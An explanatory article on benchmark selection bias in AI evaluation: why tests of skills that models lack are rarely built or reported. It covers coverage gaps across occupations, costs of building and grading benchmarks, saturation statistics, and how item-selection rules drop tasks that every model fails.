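# Benchmark selection bias: why tests of skills that AI lacks are rarely built or reported

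## What does a score of zero mean, and where does selection enter?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Benchmark scores supply most of the public evidence on how fast AI is improving. But people choose which tests to build and which results to publish, and the skills covered are not a random sample of the skills people have. Benchmark selection bias is the difference between the picture these tests give and the picture a fair sample of skills would give. The concern here is that people may be less likely to build a test, or to publish its results, when every current model would score near zero on it.

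### How attempts become a score

Rota-100 is a hypothetical benchmark with 100 tasks. Each task simulates a month on a hospital ward, in which the model has to keep the staff rota working while nurses fall ill, swap shifts and ask for leave. The model passes a task if no shift runs short of staff and nobody works illegal hours. Its score is the number of tasks it passes.

A program called a grader makes that check, and graders make mistakes. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a benchmark whose grader expected the answer "$5" and marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong. The model also needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. For Rota-100 that would be an inbox, a calendar and notes that carry over from one simulated day to the next. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, points out that anyone who tests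 an agent (a model that acts over many steps with tools) is testing the harness and the model together. Computing resources can also affect the score. When Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on the technical tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate rose as the engineers loosened the limits on those resources.

Models behave differently from one run to the next, so testers often allow several attempts. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves with a single attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance on every Rota-100 task has an expected pass@1 of 2% and an expected pass@10 of about 18%, because its chance of failing all ten attempts at a task is about 82%. Pass@1 alone can't distinguish this model from one that always solves the same two tasks and no others, which scores 2% on both measures.

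The floor of Rota-100, the lowest score it can show, is 0. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is effectively 25%, because guessing gets that score on average. The ceiling is 100 in principle, but if four of the months contain errors that make them impossible, it is 96. David Rein, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI agents can do, calls this a "noise ceiling" in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). He says that models usually do very poorly on a benchmark when it comes out, developers then improve them, and scores eventually reach saturation, where the best models score too high for the benchmark to separate them. Headroom is the gap between the best model's score and the ceiling, so with the best model at 31 and the ceiling at 96, it is 65 points.

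If every model scores 0, the result shows only that no attempt in this harness satisfied this grader. One model may have kept the ward staffed for 29 days and failed on the thirtieth, while another failed on the first morning, and both get 0. The same is true of near-zero scores, which are too close to no successes, or to guessing, to tell the models apart. To conclude that AI cannot run a rota, we need a further inference. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes this inference for high scores. People see that a model answered 430 of 500 questions correctly and credit it with "reasoning", a property they cannot observe directly. Concluding from a zero that a skill is absent is the same inference in the other direction, and it needs just as much support.

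### Three points where selection acts

Rota-100 can exist only if somebody first chooses to test that skill. A group with money for one benchmark might weigh ward rotas against fixing software bugs. A program's own tests can check a bug fix, but somebody would have to build the simulated ward from scratch. Rein told AXRP that METR focuses on software because the dangers METR worries about depend on it, developers concentrate on it, and programs can check the answers. He also accepted the objection that models are much worse at things developers have not worked on.

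The same preference appears across the field. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched the tasks in 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, accounted for 1.4% of the examples. They attribute this to "methodological convenience", meaning that builders favour tasks that are easy to state and check. That explanation doesn't involve model failure, which points to a difficulty for the whole subject. A gap in coverage (the range of skills that benchmarks test) looks the same whether builders avoided tasks on which models would score zero or tasks that were expensive to build. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also raises the possibility that builders pick domains likely to see progress within months.

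The choice of tasks affects a benchmark's conclusions as well as its coverage. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay et al., 2021) re-ranked about 55 models on subsets of SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models ranked first. A task that every model failed would have lowered all the averages without changing the rankings.

Suppose the group picks the ward anyway. It drafts 140 month-long tasks and runs three models on them, and every run fails. The tasks could be too hard for the models, or they could be broken. Anthropic's guide advises engineers to suspect the task, and recommends a reference solution, which is an answer known to pass the grader. So the group hires a ward manager, who completes 100 of the 140 tasks. This shows that those 100 are solvable, and the group drops the other 40. Without the budget for a ward manager,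 it might have dropped all 140. Or it might have shortened each task to a weekend. The best model would then pass 12 tasks and the paper's results would look better, but the benchmark would no longer test the month-long skill.

The way a benchmark is built can also lower its scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, notes that builders often select tasks adversarially, looking for what current models struggle with. Its examples include HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The strictest version, adversarial filtering, keeps only the questions that current models get wrong. A benchmark filtered this way can have a very low launch score in a subject where models already answer many questions correctly, so the low score is weak evidence that it tests a skill models lack.

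Selection enters last at reporting. Rota-100 appears in a research paper with five models at 0. A company that tests a new model on it and gets 0 again can leave the result out of the launch announcement. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. They regard these as "a curated subset", unlikely to match everything the companies run internally. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer. Because developers have so few benchmarks in common, a reader has no particular reason to notice that Rota-100 is missing.

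### Four cases that look alike

An outsider who finds no score for ward rotas cannot tell what happened, and the possibilities call for different remedies.

Perhaps no test exists. Across 43 benchmarks, a table from the study by Wang and colleagues, reproduced by the news site The Decoder, lists 6,840 tasks under "Working with Computers" and none under guiding and motivating subordinates. Those benchmarks therefore produced no low scores on that skill that anyone could hide.

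In other cases, a test exists but its results are unpublished, as with the company that left Rota-100 out of its announcement. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), which compares Indian AI models with foreign ones, cautions against reading a missing score as a zero. It says that a "Not reported" entry is often a deliberate choice and not evidence of poor performance, and that developers omit scores for reasons of strategy, cost or positioning.

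A published zero can also get little attention. ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles, was published with zeros, but the *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) gives it a usage count of 6, compared with 56 for Humanity's Last Exam and 57 for SWE-Bench, which consists of real software bugs. The zeros may not have caused this neglect. Image puzzles can't test a text-only model, and Dehghani and colleagues list inconvenient metrics and overcrowded domains among the ordinary reasons benchmarks fall out of use.

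There are also skills that nobody knows how to score. A manager who fills every shift but leaves half the nurses resentful has done part of the job badly, and no program checks for resentment. Rein gives the example of creative fiction. Money alone will not produce tests of these skills, though an outsider sees only that the tests are missing. Existing tests have a similar problem. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that roughly half test abstract things such as "reasoning" without a clear, uncontested definition, so the meaning of their scores is open to dispute.

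### Contamination and saturation are different problems

Data contamination means that a test's answers were in a model's training data. If a developer had trained a model on worked solutions to the Rota-100 months, the model's score might rise from 0 to 60 with no gain in skill. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site. Its scores barely change between runs and it passes every internal check, yet the top models are exactly those whose training data included the site. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reuse existing benchmarks or exams, which raises this risk. Writing 100 new months would expose contamination in Rota-100 but would not reduce selection bias, because the new months would still test rotas and the skills that builders passed over would still have no test.

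Saturation is trouble at the ceiling, though in the statistics it can look very much like trouble at the floor. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the noise to be expected in that gap:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE and SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

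Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and n is the number of tasks. (Taking the square root of n keeps very large benchmarks from dominating.) For Rota-100, where the top five models score from 94% to 97%, SE is 0.092, R is 0.32 and S is about 0.90, out of a maximum of 1. If the top five scored from 3% to 6%, all three values would be the same, because s(1 − s) is the same for 0.97 as for 0.03. Akhtar and colleagues account for this by also requiring scores to be near the ceiling before they call a benchmark saturated. They call bunching at lower scores stagnation, which later models may end.

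Missing scores have the same ambiguity. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported results on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, according to the *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*. Several leading models had already passed 90 on MMLU, so a missing score is not necessarily a hidden failure.

### A strong claim and a weak one

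The strong form of the claim is that people almost never build or publish tests on which every model scores near zero. The weak form is that such tests exist but make up a smaller share of published tests than a fair sample of skills would produce, and that the shortfall is worse in companies' announcements than in research papers.

The strong form is easier to refute. A long list of benchmarks, with the best model's score on the day of release, would show it to be false if one in ten started near zero. ZeroBench alone only rules out "never". Rein's remark that models typically do very poorly at the start counts slightly against the strong form, but "very poorly" could mean 20% as easily as 0%. Evidence for the strong form would be a long list with hardly any zeros, along with testimony from builders who dropped a draft because every model failed.

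Testing the weak form requires comparisons. The part about companies is easier to test. For the same models and benchmarks, a researcher could compare how often near-zero results appear in papers and in company announcements. After setting aside scores that companies dropped for being near the ceiling, a much lower rate in the announcements would support the claim, while equal rates would count against it.

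The part about skills is much harder to check because it requires knowing what a fair sample would look like. A researcher could draw skills at random from a list not made with AI in mind, such as O\*NET, the US government database of occupations that Wang and colleagues used. The researcher would then build a test for each skill and count the zeros. If published benchmarks had as large a share of zeros, the weak form would fail as well. The study would be expensive, and it would have to skip every skill that nobody knows how to score, which may be where many of the zeros are.

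Existing surveys start from benchmarks that are already visible. Baack and colleagues recorded the benchmarks that companies chose to highlight. Akhtar and colleagues took benchmarks from developers' reports, keeping only those that appeared in at least five reports and had leaderboard data for several models. Rota-100 has one paper and no announcements, so it would probably be in neither collection. If the group had given up after its first 140 failures, there would be no paper. Nobody can count abandoned drafts unless builders register their plans before the pilot run. For now, researchers can start with a list of skills and look for the ones that have no test.

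## Which skills have no benchmark, and why?

Wang and colleagues have come closest to a search of this kind. They searched 43 agent benchmarks for the skills listed in O\*NET, which sorts what people do at work into 41 activities, such as "Getting Information", coaching, staffing and operating vehicles. They also searched for each of O\*NET's 23 job families, such as management and legal work.

### What the matching found

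Those benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. To save money, the researchers drew tasks in batches of five and stopped when further batches added almost no new activities or families, which left 10,288 examples. They gave GPT-5 each example with the full O\*NET lists and asked it to name every entry that applied. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of implementing bubble sort, a simple way of sorting a list, which goes under writing and maintaining computer programs in the list of job tasks and "Working with Computers" in the list of activities.

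The 6,840 examples under "Working with Computers" make up about two thirds of the sample. The chart in The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* has empty rows for developing teams and guiding subordinates. Still, the 43 benchmarks together include examples of 35 of the 41 activities (85.4%), but only 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%). The share is higher for activities because one example can count towards several of them while staying inside one or two occupations. About a third of the examples count towards four or more activities.

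Wang and colleagues stress that the two most heavily tested activities, getting information and working with computers, account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of US employment, after weighting each job by how much the activity matters in it. Those shares are about average, since an equal split among 41 activities would give each 2.4%, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. The two activities still have far more than an average share of the tests.

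*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026), from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, manually mapped 452 publicly reported benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found a much larger gap than the first mapping. Seventeen activities had no benchmark, including coaching, staffing, negotiating and operating vehicles.

Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Hudson counted only benchmarks listed on LLM Stats, a website that collects published scores. Wang and colleagues included two benchmarks of physical work and Sotopia, a test of social intelligence that they mapped to 19 of the 41 activities.

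The rest depends on what counts as "covering" an activity, and even Hudson's mapping looks generous. It lists 21 benchmarks under "Assisting and Caring for Others", including several versions of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and WMT23, a translation test. A good MMLU score would not convince a patient that somebody can look after them. Under a stricter rule, more than 17 activities would probably have no benchmark.

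The study by Wang and colleagues leaves out single-step tests, which the researchers note are already plentiful in many fields with few agent benchmarks. It also says little about physical work, since most robotics benchmarks either test basic movements such as grasping or state their goals in pictures, which the method couldn't match to O\*NET.

The paper also gives two accounts of how people checked GPT-5's matching. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 examples, with about 90% agreement. In an appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from every benchmark and agreed with the model 92% to 93% of the time. Either rate is high enough to support a contrast between 6,840 and zero, but the figures for small categories are less reliable. The paper's 1.4% for management is a share of 19,179 examples, a total that exceeds the sample presumably because one example can count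 in several job families. DeepLearning.AI's summary puts management at 676 examples, which would be 3.5%. By either figure, management has far fewer examples than computing and mathematics, which has 8,622.

### Why builders leave skills out

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, which they infer from the distribution of tasks. People who build benchmarks describe several difficulties that fit this explanation. Two such builders, Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tom Adamczewski, an engineer there, discussed the subject on its podcast, *Epoch After Hours*.

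A benchmark needs people to write its tasks. Building GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, required hiring specialists to write questions, having others review each one, and asking specialists in other fields to try them. Adamczewski guesses that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on GDPval, which collects tasks from many occupations.

Tests of a particular workplace take even more work. Hudson explains that a bank would struggle to maintain its own because experts must write cases that distinguish between good models and revise them whenever products or regulations change, and each new model must pass a security review before anyone can test it. Some organisations do this anyway. Burnham suspects that AI companies have large internal suites based on real office work, so skills with no public benchmark may still have private ones.

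Researchers who start from O\*NET also face the cost of writing tasks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) calls studying thousands of tasks "prohibitively costly" and uses a small set of shared skills instead. It also includes only skills that are "feasible for automation". This filter may exclude little more than physical work, but it is much closer to benchmark selection bias because it selects skills by what the researchers expect AI to manage rather than by cost.

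Grading a benchmark can take more work than writing it, because the grading must be repeated for every model. Adamczewski distinguishes grading by a program, a language model or a person. He says that using people would once have been "ludicrous", when benchmarks had around a thousand tasks. On Rota-100, a ward manager who needed two hours to assess each simulated month would spend 200 hours on each new model. A program could count understaffed shifts in minutes, so a builder has good reason to score those and leave out the nurses' resentment.

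This is starting to change, as benchmarks get smaller and each attempt gets more expensive. Adamczewski mentions an experiment at Anthropic in which Claude wrote a C compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run). When a single output costs tens of thousands of dollars in computing, paying an expert for a day to grade it adds little to the total. Language models are cheaper judges, but Burnham is wary of relying on their vaguer judgements. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of corporate law, consulting and investment banking, deals with this by giving the model judge a detailed rubric, with points for things such as addressing a particular clause in a contract. An expert still has to write the rubric, which reduces the saving.

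Automatic checking also requires the builder to state in advance what counts as success. Two experienced ward managers might disagree about whether to refuse a nurse's request for leave, yet both might run good wards. Wang and colleagues give ambiguous objectives as one reason management and legal work are hard to test.

Long tasks make every other part of a benchmark more expensive. In Epoch's MirrorCode, a model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code, and some attempts use hundreds of millions of tokens (the units of text that models process), or even a billion. To compare models with people, Epoch would need to pay engineers for weeks of work. Adamczewski has no such data, only personal guesses about how long the tasks would take a person. A test of skill at developing a team might have to run for months before anyone could tell whether the team had improved.

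It would also need a team. A builder can hire people to play the subordinates, and pay them for every attempt, or simulate them with language models. Hudson cites τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that simulates its customers, which is cheaper. But a simulated nurse may forgive a bad rota more readily than a real nurse would, in which case the score is a poor measure of how well a model would run a real ward. Physical settings allow similar compromises. Burnham mentions somebody who sent Claude photographs of his surroundings and asked it to teach him to make coffee. A benchmark like that would not need a robot to test whether a model can direct physical work.

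None of these costs depends on models doing badly, so the empty rows alone are not evidence that builders avoid zeros.

Demand could also explain some of the pattern. The Decoder cites an Anthropic analysis in which software development made up nearly half of the tool calls by agents on Anthropic's public API (the service through which other companies' software uses Claude). If 19,179 is the right total for benchmark examples, about 45% of them are in computing and mathematics. The benchmarks would then match what people do with agents fairly well, even though they match what people do at work poorly. People presumably use agents most where agents succeed, so benchmarks that reflect this use would favor skills that models already have, even if nobody avoided tests on which models would score zero.

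### Epoch's old recipe

The cheapest benchmarks to build avoid nearly all of these costs. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes their usual design: the tasks are text only, the answers are easy to grade, each task takes an expert at most several hours, and experts still do better than models. This design worked well for years, but by May 2026, when the article appeared, models had saturated GPQA and many other benchmarks of this type. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of the four features, and the cost of building the benchmark depends heavily on which one.

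The easiest option is to build a benchmark that isn't limited to text. Epoch's staff bought a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, and gave models the instruction manual. The models had to identify the step in which each part first appears. Top models scored around 40%. Epoch has no strong human baseline, but its informal trials suggest that people can do the task in well under half an hour. According to the article, one person can still make a meaningful benchmark of this sort in a week.

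Testing longer tasks takes more computing power and more care in choosing the subject. Older tests of length filled a model's input with text that it had to keep track of. These tests may soon be too easy. On GraphWalks, one such test, Claude Mythos reached 80%, while earlier models had scored below 40%. Epoch sees more room for harder tests in long runs of strategy games and in very large software projects, such as writing a C compiler as efficient as those programmers already use.

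Hard-to-grade work requires human judges, and the cheapest way to get them is to use an institution that already has them. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, marked AI-written proofs by the criteria they used for the students. Epoch suggests that journals and short-story competitions could do something similar. One drawback is that human judging is slower. Burnham points out on the podcast that when a new company releases an interesting model, anybody can run it on an automatic benchmark that day. Human judging requires assembling a panel, and several academic fields are already short of reviewers.

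A builder can also give up the requirement that experts do better. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. Grading still takes little work, but suitable problems are scarce because they must be interesting, unsolved and checkable by a program. Burnham says that AI systems are not good at finding them. The builder also has no reference solution, and so cannot compare a run of failures with anyone's success.

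Three of these changes would help with a benchmark for guiding subordinates. It would need human judges and long tasks, and it might need to go beyond text. It would also need subordinates to guide, which the recipe doesn't include.

### Do checkable tasks favour AI?

The costs can explain why a skill has no benchmark, whether or not models have that skill. Adam Scholl links missing benchmarks to what models can do in *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), an essay about METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes half the time. Scholl argues that benchmarks tend to cover the tasks AI does unusually well, because they need tasks whose criteria for success are known in advance. He says such tasks tend to be easier and developers can train models on the criteria, so benchmark scores may overstate AI's abilities.

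The claim about known criteria fits the METR suite that Scholl criticises, which has 170 precisely specified tasks with automatic checks, but it is too strong for benchmarks in general. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance jobs, both use human graders, and the Olympiad judges revise their marking rubrics while they mark. Human judgement makes it possible to test skills that nobody can reduce to a rule. A weaker version of the claim still holds, because the problems in these cases are ones that somebody has already solved. Graders for the Remote Labor Index, for example, compare the model's work with work that a client accepted.

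Scholl argues that known criteria make a problem easier because, if people can say exactly what a solution must look like, the solution is probably close to what they already know. He accepts that some famous open problems in science and mathematics are exceptions. In a footnote, he suggests that they may be famous more for their unusual clarity than for their importance, because clear problems are more likely to get onto famous lists or attract prizes. If so, the exceptions are well known but rare, and Burnham's difficulty in finding suitable problems for Epoch's collection is mild support for this view.

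MirrorCode fits Scholl's claim less well. A copy must behave identically to the original program whether the original has a hundred lines or a hundred thousand, although longer programs are much harder to copy. This doesn't refute Scholl, who claims only a tendency with all else equal, but it does mean that a builder can make tasks much harder while keeping the criteria for success equally clear.

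The premise has a bigger problem with ordinary work. Scholl is concerned with discoveries and inventions, where people often can't state the criteria because they don't yet understand the answer. Managers can already recognise a well-run ward, but managing one lacks written criteria because nobody has turned their judgement into a program. Many thousands of people do this job without having to go beyond existing knowledge. The lack of a checkable rule for activities such as coaching and staffing is therefore very little evidence of how hard they are.

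Scholl offers no measurements for this premise, and the replies to his essay add little. One commenter finds "very weak evidence" for a benchmark bias in METR's comparison of neater and messier tasks, because METR had no very messy tasks. Another accepts that messiness may affect performance at a given moment but disputes that it affects the trend.

The argument is most convincing on training. Scholl presumes that companies pay for benchmarks because they can use them as training targets. Branford and Kraft (2026) report in *The Benchmark Trap* that developers are commonly assumed to choose training examples that resemble SWE-bench tasks, but they do not present this as established. Clear criteria may also help a model during the test. Adamczewski says that models can keep working on MirrorCode through many times the text they can hold at once, because the precise specification lets them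 track their progress.

A known criterion makes training possible, but developers don't train on everything they could. Chess puzzles are easy to check, yet models have made what Burnham calls "halting progress" on Epoch's set of them. He says this is presumably because AI companies care less about chess.

Branford and Kraft's argument that benchmarks determine which systems people build also complicates the explanation for missing tests. If they are right, models may be bad at guiding subordinates because nobody tests it, even if builders never avoided testing it because models were bad at it. A table of untested skills would look the same either way. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to know what scores builders expected from models when they chose which skills to test.

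Benchmark builders also look for questions that models fail, which works against Scholl's conclusion. Epoch AI describes finding these weak spots as part of the job. A benchmark can therefore cover a subject that favours AI but use questions chosen to be hard for it. Scholl's argument covers only the choice of subject and gives no way to weigh the two effects.

### When somebody tests a neglected skill

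Even if Scholl is right about everything, models could be just as good at the skills that benchmarks leave out, or only somewhat worse. An empty row in an O\*NET table is a missing measurement. The best available evidence of how models would score comes from tests of neglected kinds of work, and the results are mixed.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) includes 101 questions linked to the work of human resources managers. Agent benchmarks barely cover management, yet GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 0.91 on these questions. However, the benchmark adequately covers only two of the ten activities relevant to the job. For environmental programme managers, the models averaged 0.88 on questions that cover one activity out of eight. The models therefore did well on some parts of these jobs that other benchmarks had neglected, but the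 remaining parts are still untested.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are useful to compare because both use human graders and cover work beyond programming. When Burnham and Adamczewski recorded their podcast, models were close to saturating GDPval but nowhere near saturating the Remote Labor Index. Burnham emphasises that GDPval tasks are self-contained. The model receives the documents it needs and returns a document. The Remote Labor Index consists of real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, most of which require multimedia work. One of its creators described a test case in which a model had to draw the Superman logo and produced an unrecognisable blob.

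Adamczewski, who built MirrorCode, expected it to be very hard, but models saturated many of the early tasks during development. They recreated a program of about 16,000 lines that converts a simple text format into web pages, a job he guesses would take an unassisted engineer several weeks. They had not fully solved the hardest tasks, at around 100,000 lines, within a billion tokens. Benchmark builders had left such long projects largely untested, and models turned out to be quite good at them, at least when the specification was exact.

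Social skills look less promising. Wang and colleagues also examined records of agents working on their benchmarks and found that the agents struggled to coordinate with others, even on simpler tasks. This fits the suspicion of hidden zeros. But the agents also struggled to find and retrieve information, even though "Getting Information" is one of the two most heavily tested activities, so a skill can be a weak point even when it has thousands of test examples.

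Across these cases, the format of the work predicts the result better than how neglected the skill was. Models did well when they received text and a clear, self-contained assignment, and worse when the job involved images or other people. This is some reason to expect low scores on guiding subordinates, but far from enough to expect zero. The cases are also a biased sample, because each is a skill that somebody found a practical way to test.

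Newer benchmarks may not cover the skills that have no benchmark soon. JobBench, which Stanford SALT Lab announced in May 2026, takes its tasks from work that professionals want to delegate to AI. A ward manager, for example, may want to delegate the rota but not the conversation with a nurse who is thinking of leaving.

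## Why does a test that every model fails tell its builder so little?

Cost explains many of the missing tests, but suppose somebody pays to build Rota-100, a ward manager completes all 100 months, and five models score 0. Even if the tasks are sound and the grader made no mistakes, these scores don't show which model is best or whether this year's models are better than last year's, which is probably what the builder wanted to know.

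### What 100 failures rule out

A model that scores 0 out of 100 may still have some chance of success. If it passes tasks of this kind with probability p, and its result on one task doesn't affect its result on the next, it fails all 100 with probability (1 − p)^100. For p = 1%, that is about 37%, so a model this good would often score zero. To find out how good the model could plausibly be, we look for the p at which 100 failures would have only a 5% chance:

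(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

If a model fails all 100 tasks in a test, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives nearly the same answer. The bound still holds if some tasks are harder than others, but it then applies to the average success rate. It also requires the tasks to be independent. If the calendar tool in the test harness crashes every time, the 100 failures have the same cause and give little more evidence than one failure would.

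With fewer attempts, the bound is much looser. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, describe how engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote 100 software tasks, running each one five times on Claude Opus 5 while they built it. Five failures leave an upper bound of 45% on the model's chance of passing that task. A builder who abandons a draft after five failures may be abandoning something the model would pass two times in five. (Toptal's engineers had to check any such result, since a broken grader would also produce it.)

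Such a test can also hide differences between models. Suppose one model passes 0.1% of ward months and another passes 1%. The first scores 0 on Rota-100 about 90% of the time and the second about 37% of the time, so both score 0 about 33% of the time, and the builder sees no difference even though one model has ten times the pass rate of the other. A tenfold difference between 5% and 50% would be obvious on the same 100 tasks. For a 95% chance of seeing even one success, the builder would need about 300 tasks for the better model and about 3,000 for the worse one.

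The usual formula for statistical error gives no useful estimate when every model scores 0. Akhtar and colleagues base the error in their saturation index on s(1 − s), which is 0 when the score s is 0, as if the result were certain. If the top five models all score 0, R in their formula becomes 0 divided by 0, so the index is undefined.

Real models' scores cluster near zero in the same way. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, four of the seven models tested earned full marks on 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. Their scores range more widely, from 32% to 40%, when the benchmark gives partial credit.

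A score of 0 out of 100 puts a model's success rate between 0 and about 3%, whereas a score of 50 leaves it anywhere from about 40% to 60%. A hospital that wants to know whether a model can run its rota therefore gets a clear answer from a zero. But builders decide which tests exist, and a builder who wants to compare five models learns almost nothing when all five score zero.

### Why item selection drops tasks that everyone fails

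Item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams, puts a number on this loss. It treats each result as depending on the ability of the model and the difficulty of the task (the "item"). Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, give its simplest form:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is 4.6 units below, the chance is 1%.

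The theory also defines a task's information, which measures how much the result narrows the estimate of the model's ability. In the simplest form, this is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. An even chance gives 0.25, the maximum, while a 1% chance gives 0.0099. It takes about 25 tasks at 1% to learn as much as from one at even odds, because the model's failure on them is easy to predict. The standard error of the estimated ability is 0.2 units with 100 tasks at even odds and about one unit with 100 tasks at 1%.

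*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used a fuller version to shorten eight safety benchmarks. This version adds a discrimination parameter, a, which measures how sharply a task separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it, and the information becomes a²p(1 − p). For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate a model's full score, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%.

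Before fitting anything, they removed items with no valid answers and items on which all 192 models got the same result, which cut the collection from 5,255 items to 5,067. Items with identical results carry no information about differences between those models, and they also make fitting harder. If every model fails a task, a higher difficulty always fits the failures better than a lower one, so the estimated difficulty increases without limit.

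The 188 removed items include some that every model passed, so the figure doesn't show how many hard tasks the rule eliminates. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a similar rule. It discards items whose results have a variance of 0.0001 or less across models, then ranks the rest by their information, summed over the models. With pass/fail results, the first step removes only items on which all models got the same result, since one pass among several hundred models is enough to keep an item. If only one model passed a task, the second step ranks it near the bottom, because it gives little information about nearly all the others.

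Dropping such tasks is reasonable in these studies, which are meant to reproduce a long benchmark's results with fewer items. A task that every model fails adds the same 0 to every score. Dropping weak items can also remove mistakes. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports that many items that did little to separate strong models from weak ones had wrong answers in the answer key.

The shortened test is misleading when people take it as a measure of the skill. Suppose every model fails the same 20 months of Rota-100 and the best model passes 60 of the others. If the builder drops those 20 and reports the percentage passed of the remaining 80, the best score rises from 60% to 75% with no change in the model. The headroom shrinks from 40 points to 25, and the score no longer reflects the months that every model fails.

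Zhou and colleagues found signs that established benchmarks contain few tasks beyond the best models. They fitted a related statistical model to 12 language models' results on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3.0. However, the statistical model also gives each item a "feasibility", the highest success rate that even very able models can reach on it. When no language model passes a task, low feasibility explains the result as well as high difficulty does. Some of the hardest tasks may therefore have been rated as impossible instead of difficult, which would make the benchmarks look easier than they are.

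### Small models decide which tests developers keep

AI developers have the same problem when they prepare to train a model. They may have several candidate collections of text and can't afford to train a full-size model on each. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train a small model on each collection and choose the collection whose model does best. If all the small models score zero on a test, the test can't help developers choose.

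Small models score zero or no better than chance on many tests. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), models with up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did no better than chance on multiple-choice benchmarks. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares training methods using models with 150 million parameters. All of them scored 0% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, so the researchers excluded it. They also excluded three tests on which the models gave the same answer to every question. The five tests they kept all showed differences of at least two percentage points. The paper mentions the 0% score only to explain why LAMBADA was excluded.

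Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, turned this habit into explicit rules in 2024. *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* describes how the company's researchers collected 185 tasks in nine languages and ran them on models with 1.5 billion parameters at intervals during training. They kept 96 tasks, looking for scores that were above random guessing (zero for free-form answers), rose as training went on, varied little between repeated runs and ranked the models consistently.

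The researchers acknowledged that scores on harder tasks, especially in mathematics, can stay at the level of guessing for much of training. They called such tasks useful but did not want them for this purpose. They insisted on steady improvement because without it nobody can be sure a model will ever improve at the task. Under these rules, the finished collection has no Thai reasoning tasks, because scores on every one were too noisy and rose too unreliably.

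More recent collections use the same approach. Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025), in *FIN-bench-v2*, chose tests of Finnish by training five models with 2.15 billion parameters. One of their rules requires a typical score to exceed the task's baseline by more than three times its normal variation. This rule keeps out tasks on which models merely guess. (Their separate rule on guessing excludes nothing as written, because it requires a measure that can't be negative to be at least zero.)

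The Finnish versions of MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) did not qualify, nor did a test of arithmetic. Kytöniemi and colleagues say that the excluded tests gave no reliable trends at this scale or in this setup, which doesn't necessarily mean that scores were near zero. They then ran Gemma 3 27B and three other large models on the remaining tests. The large models therefore took only tests chosen using small models' results, although they might have done well on some of the excluded ones. The group published the files needed to run the excluded tests, so anyone can check how large models score on them.

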